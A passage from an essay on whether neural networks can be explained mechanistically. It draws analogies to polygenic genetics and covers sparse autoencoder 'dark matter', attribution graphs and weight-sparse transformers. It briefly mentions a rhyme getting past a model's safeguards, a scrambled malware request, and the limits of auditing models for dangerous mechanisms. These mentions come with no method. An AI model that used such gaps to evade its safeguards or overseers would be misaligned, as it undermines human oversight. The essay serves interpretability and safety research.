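|---|---|---|
| Detecting weak effects | Requires very large samples | Mostly removed for single components |
| Telling causes from correlates | Linkage disequilibrium and confounding get in the way | Mostly removed, if researchers have the right units |
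| Compressing many causes into a short account | Unsolved for most traits | Remains |
| Holding up on new inputs | Scores lose accuracy in other populations | Remains, though a known mechanism can help |

A GWAS needs about 900,000 people for a 50% chance of detecting a typical height variant, because everything else that differs between people obscures its effect. A network gives the same output each time it processes the same prompt, so when researchers run a prompt with and without a neuron, any difference in the output, however small, is due to that neuron. Testing neurons one at a time still misses some effects, because if two neurons can replace each other, the output changes only when researchers switch off both. Testing combinations is harder because there are so many. The 3,200 neurons behind one arithmetic operation form about 5 million pairs and 5.5 billion groups of three.

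Switching off a component also shows whether it causes a behavior or only correlates with it, at least on the prompts tested. But choosing the component is difficult. A variant is a real position in the genome, whereas features come from a second network that researchers trained to find them, and the original network may not compute with those features.

When something has many causes, no experiment can reduce their number. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers an artificial network for which scientists know every connection, the activity of every neuron and the full history of training. They would still have to decide what it means to understand how the network computes.

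Complete access also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold on new inputs. Researchers can run a network on any input they think of, but not on every possible input. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components behind one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

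### How much a short list of mechanisms covers

How serious the compression limit is depends on how unequal the mechanisms are. Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis gives a way to estimate this. Suppose that a network has learned a million quanta and that the *k*th most used one is relevant to a share of predictions proportional to *k*<sup>−1.083</sup>, as the exponent for Pythia implies. The *n* most used quanta then account for this share of the total reduction in loss:

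(1 + 2<sup>−1.083</sup> + … + *n*<sup>−1.083</sup>) / (1 + 2<sup>−1.083</sup> + … + 1,000,000<sup>−1.083</sup>)

For *n* = 10,000 this is 7.02/8.80, or 80%.

| Most-used quanta on the list | Share of the loss reduction | Share if all quanta mattered equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 10% |

Under the power law, the most important 1% of quanta account for four-fifths of what the network has learned, as measured by loss. If all quanta mattered equally, they would account for only 1%. A partial explanation can therefore be useful even when a network has a million mechanisms. A nearly complete one requires many more quanta, about 270,000 to reach 95% and about 760,000 to reach 99%.

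Nobody knows how many quanta a real network has, or whether it has any, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions. With no upper limit on the number of quanta, the top 10,000 would account for only 56%. If the exponent were instead −1.24, the value Michaud and colleagues measured from groups of tokens, the top 10,000 out of a million would account for 93%.

The average also hides what is missing from the list. The 100,000th quantum is relevant to only about one prediction in 2.3 million, so leaving it out barely changes the total. But a service that generates a billion tokens a day would use it more than 400 times daily. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly argue that compressed explanations, which keep only the main features, lose the unusual cases that are often the dangerous ones.

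The calculation also assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum, whereas most tokens in Michaud and colleagues' data looked polygenic. Suppose a prediction needs five quanta, drawn independently according to how often the network uses them. A list with 80% coverage will contain all five in only 0.8⁵ = 33% of cases. If it needs ten, the figure is 11%. A list that accounts for most of a network's learning may therefore fully explain only a minority of its outputs.

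### Dark matter in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders never rebuild a network's activations perfectly, and researchers call the part they miss "dark matter". The most hopeful explanation is that the autoencoders' feature dictionaries are still too small and that larger ones will add the missing features. In genetics, larger samples accounted for much of the missing heritability of height by revealing variants that earlier studies could not detect.

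Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this is probably only part of the answer. They used a linear formula to predict the errors of different-sized autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from the original activations. The formula predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders, and predicted the size of the error even better. Larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

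By contrast, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, so long as the number of features active at once was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret, so it probably contains few undiscovered features of the usual kind. Leaving it out still worsened the network's predictions in proportion to its size. If the trend continues beyond the sizes tested, no dictionary will be large enough to remove it.

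The amount of dark matter is hard to express as a single figure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But about 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, which the autoencoders reconstruct almost exactly, and they leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Similarly, in a sample of newborns and adults, a formula that used only age would explain most of the variance in height but not why one adult is taller than another. Circuits built from autoencoder features also depend on what the autoencoders miss. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the reconstruction error from the residual stream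 severely disrupts the model.

Autoencoders are also more likely to miss rare features than common ones. When the artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common. A GWAS has a similar bias, but geneticists can reduce it by recruiting more people, whereas an autoencoder's training does little to reward learning rare features.

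### What attribution graphs capture

Explaining a computation requires knowing how features affect each other as well as which ones are active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this, which Lindsey and colleagues then applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features that imitates the network's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
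2. For a particular prompt, they keep the original network's attention patterns fixed and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The combined system then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

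The error nodes make the output match, but nobody can interpret them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much the graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node.

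For one representative prompt in a small 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. Replacement is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the influence at each step comes from error nodes, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. Later work reports higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and *Cross-Layer TopK* gives 0.90 and 0.62. These figures come from different models and settings, so they don't measure progress over time.

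Without the error nodes, the transcoder is a much weaker substitute. In the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that a transcoder can rebuild MLP outputs well without being a good replacement for the whole network, so reconstruction and replacement need separate tests.

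A complete graph is also too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues show what happens as they prune the graph for a prompt about an acronym, counting every removed node as an error:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the influence, and reaching 0.87 takes nearly nine times as many. This pattern resembles the curve from the quanta hypothesis, but it comes from a single prompt.

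Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published examples from these successes, and say that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Some failures occur because the method takes attention patterns as given. For example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended with "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

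Other failures come from unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful. The missing part of an explanation can thus be concentrated in the kind of case that safety researchers most want to understand.

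An attribution graph also describes the transcoder's mechanisms, which may differ from the network's own. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original network and compared the effects with those in the combined system. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged increasingly in later layers. Intervention can therefore confirm individual steps of an explanation more easily than the whole chain.

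### When many parts have a short description

A system with many parts can still have a short description. The 2015 neuroscience paper gives the example of a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers then describe the activity of all 5,000 neurons, so recording each neuron separately would make the network look far more complicated than it is.

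Training can also shorten the description of what a network does. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at this point, as if it had replaced a long list of cases with a general rule. The small network that does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform learned such a rule.

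Whether a short description exists depends largely on the task. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following just three rules. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to shorten. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle generates these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them.

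This makes the second premise convincing for a large language model as a whole, but much less convincing for a particular behaviour. Even for factual knowledge, a short account could describe how the network looks up a fact without listing the facts, just as a person can explain how to use an encyclopaedia without reciting it. But the network may not separate the lookup method from the facts so neatly.

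Current methods also tend to produce longer descriptions as they improve. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the computation but splits one idea into many features. The researchers dealt with this by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

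Another way to shorten the description is to look for simple regularities across networks, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends this approach and cites evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations. Scaling laws are another such regularity. The exponent for Pythia predicts how much the average loss should fall when a model doubles in size, but not which tokens the larger model will predict better. Similarly, the breeder's equation predicts the average wool yield of the next generation of sheep but does not explain how sheep grow wool.

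Lillicrap and Kording had already warned that the comparison with a gas might mislead, because gas molecules of one kind are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each neuron in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of its whole history. The same is true of a trained network's neurons. A commenter on the essay adds a practical objection that if a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters won't reveal that weakness. The author replied that a general principle could guide research without being precise, and still saw value in studying features and circuits.

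### Whether understanding has to be short

Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding has so far required compactness. They therefore suggest explaining how a network learns instead of what its weights do. The code to define and train an object-recognition network can fit in under 100 lines, and anyone who understands it can change it and predict some of the results.

The training code explains how a network was produced, but not why it gave a particular harmful answer. Two networks trained with the same code on different data can behave very differently. Similarly, evolutionary theory explains why the sickle cell mutation is common where malaria is common, but biologists needed to know about haemoglobin and BCL11A to develop the treatment Casgevy.

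Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend mechanistic explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that it is possible to define how well an explanation fits a network. They say interpretability research should produce causal, falsifiable explanations of what is actually in the model, but an explanation could meet all these conditions and still be thousands of pages long.

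It therefore helps to distinguish explanation from understanding, because an explanation can be correct but too long to hold in mind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts, and this distinction is a good example of why.

Descriptions can also be useful when they are too long to remember. Aircraft mechanics work from manuals of many thousands of pages, because they can usually repair one part without thinking about all the others. A long description of a network would be useful in the same way if the network's mechanisms were similarly separate. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses parallel pathways, partly meets this condition. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, so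 the last digit was wrong but the size was still about right. It is unknown how often mechanisms in large models are this separate, and strong interactions between them would make a manual much less useful.

The third premise is therefore too strong. Grasping a whole system at once requires a short description, but people can understand one part of a system, or use a long description a page at a time.

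### What partial mechanisms are good for

Even if all three premises were true, explanations wouldn't have to be purely statistical. BCL11A is one of many influences on fetal haemoglobin, and knowing how it works was enough to develop a treatment. Similarly, researchers can intervene on a particular mechanism in a neural network and show that it contributes to an answer without knowing all the others.

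Partial knowledge is much less useful for showing that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say that examining a model for dangerous mechanisms and finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed one. A safety auditor therefore has to worry about everything not yet found, unlike a drug developer, who can succeed with one good target.

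Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down instead. They favour representation engineering, which reads and steers patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. This avoids describing thousands of mechanisms. But a single direction of activity is an even more compressed summary than a circuit, so their objection about losing edge cases applies to it at least as strongly. The probes that reversed their meaning during a conversation are examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best reply is that engineers can test and improve such a method without a full explanation of why it works.

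Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In March 2025 it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team called for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use whatever method works best, whether or not it reveals a mechanism. Dairy breeders made the same choice and did very well. However, breeders can measure milk yield directly, while some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rare or hard to recognize, so it is difficult to build a task that tests whether a method detects them.

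### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Researchers could also avoid the compression problem by training networks whose mechanisms are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

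They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

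The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

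Another circuit shows how understanding a mechanism can help predict a model's behavior on new inputs. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. They tried longer lists, and the model made this error. A high score on ordinary test cases would not have revealed the weakness.

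These results count against the second premise for simple tasks. A dense network may spread a computation over many components because nothing in its training discourages this, even though the task doesn't require it. But the researchers picked simple tasks and interpreted only three circuits in detail, spending about a day on each. Sparse weights also wouldn't shorten the list of facts about balloons. Forcing more weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable. Larger models do better on both capability and simplicity, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

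Weight-sparse training also changes what researchers are studying. A geneticist who bred a plant whose height depended on three genes could explain that plant's height completely, but that would not explain the height of ordinary plants. To connect sparse networks to ordinary dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They aim to have the sparse model carry out the dense model's computation in a readable form.

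The results with bridges are preliminary, and matching activations doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms. The bracket circuit provides some more direct evidence, because the long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models also average over the text, although their errors could have another cause. Each bridge is also a form of sparse autoencoder, so it may leave some of the dense model's activity untranslated, as other autoencoders do.
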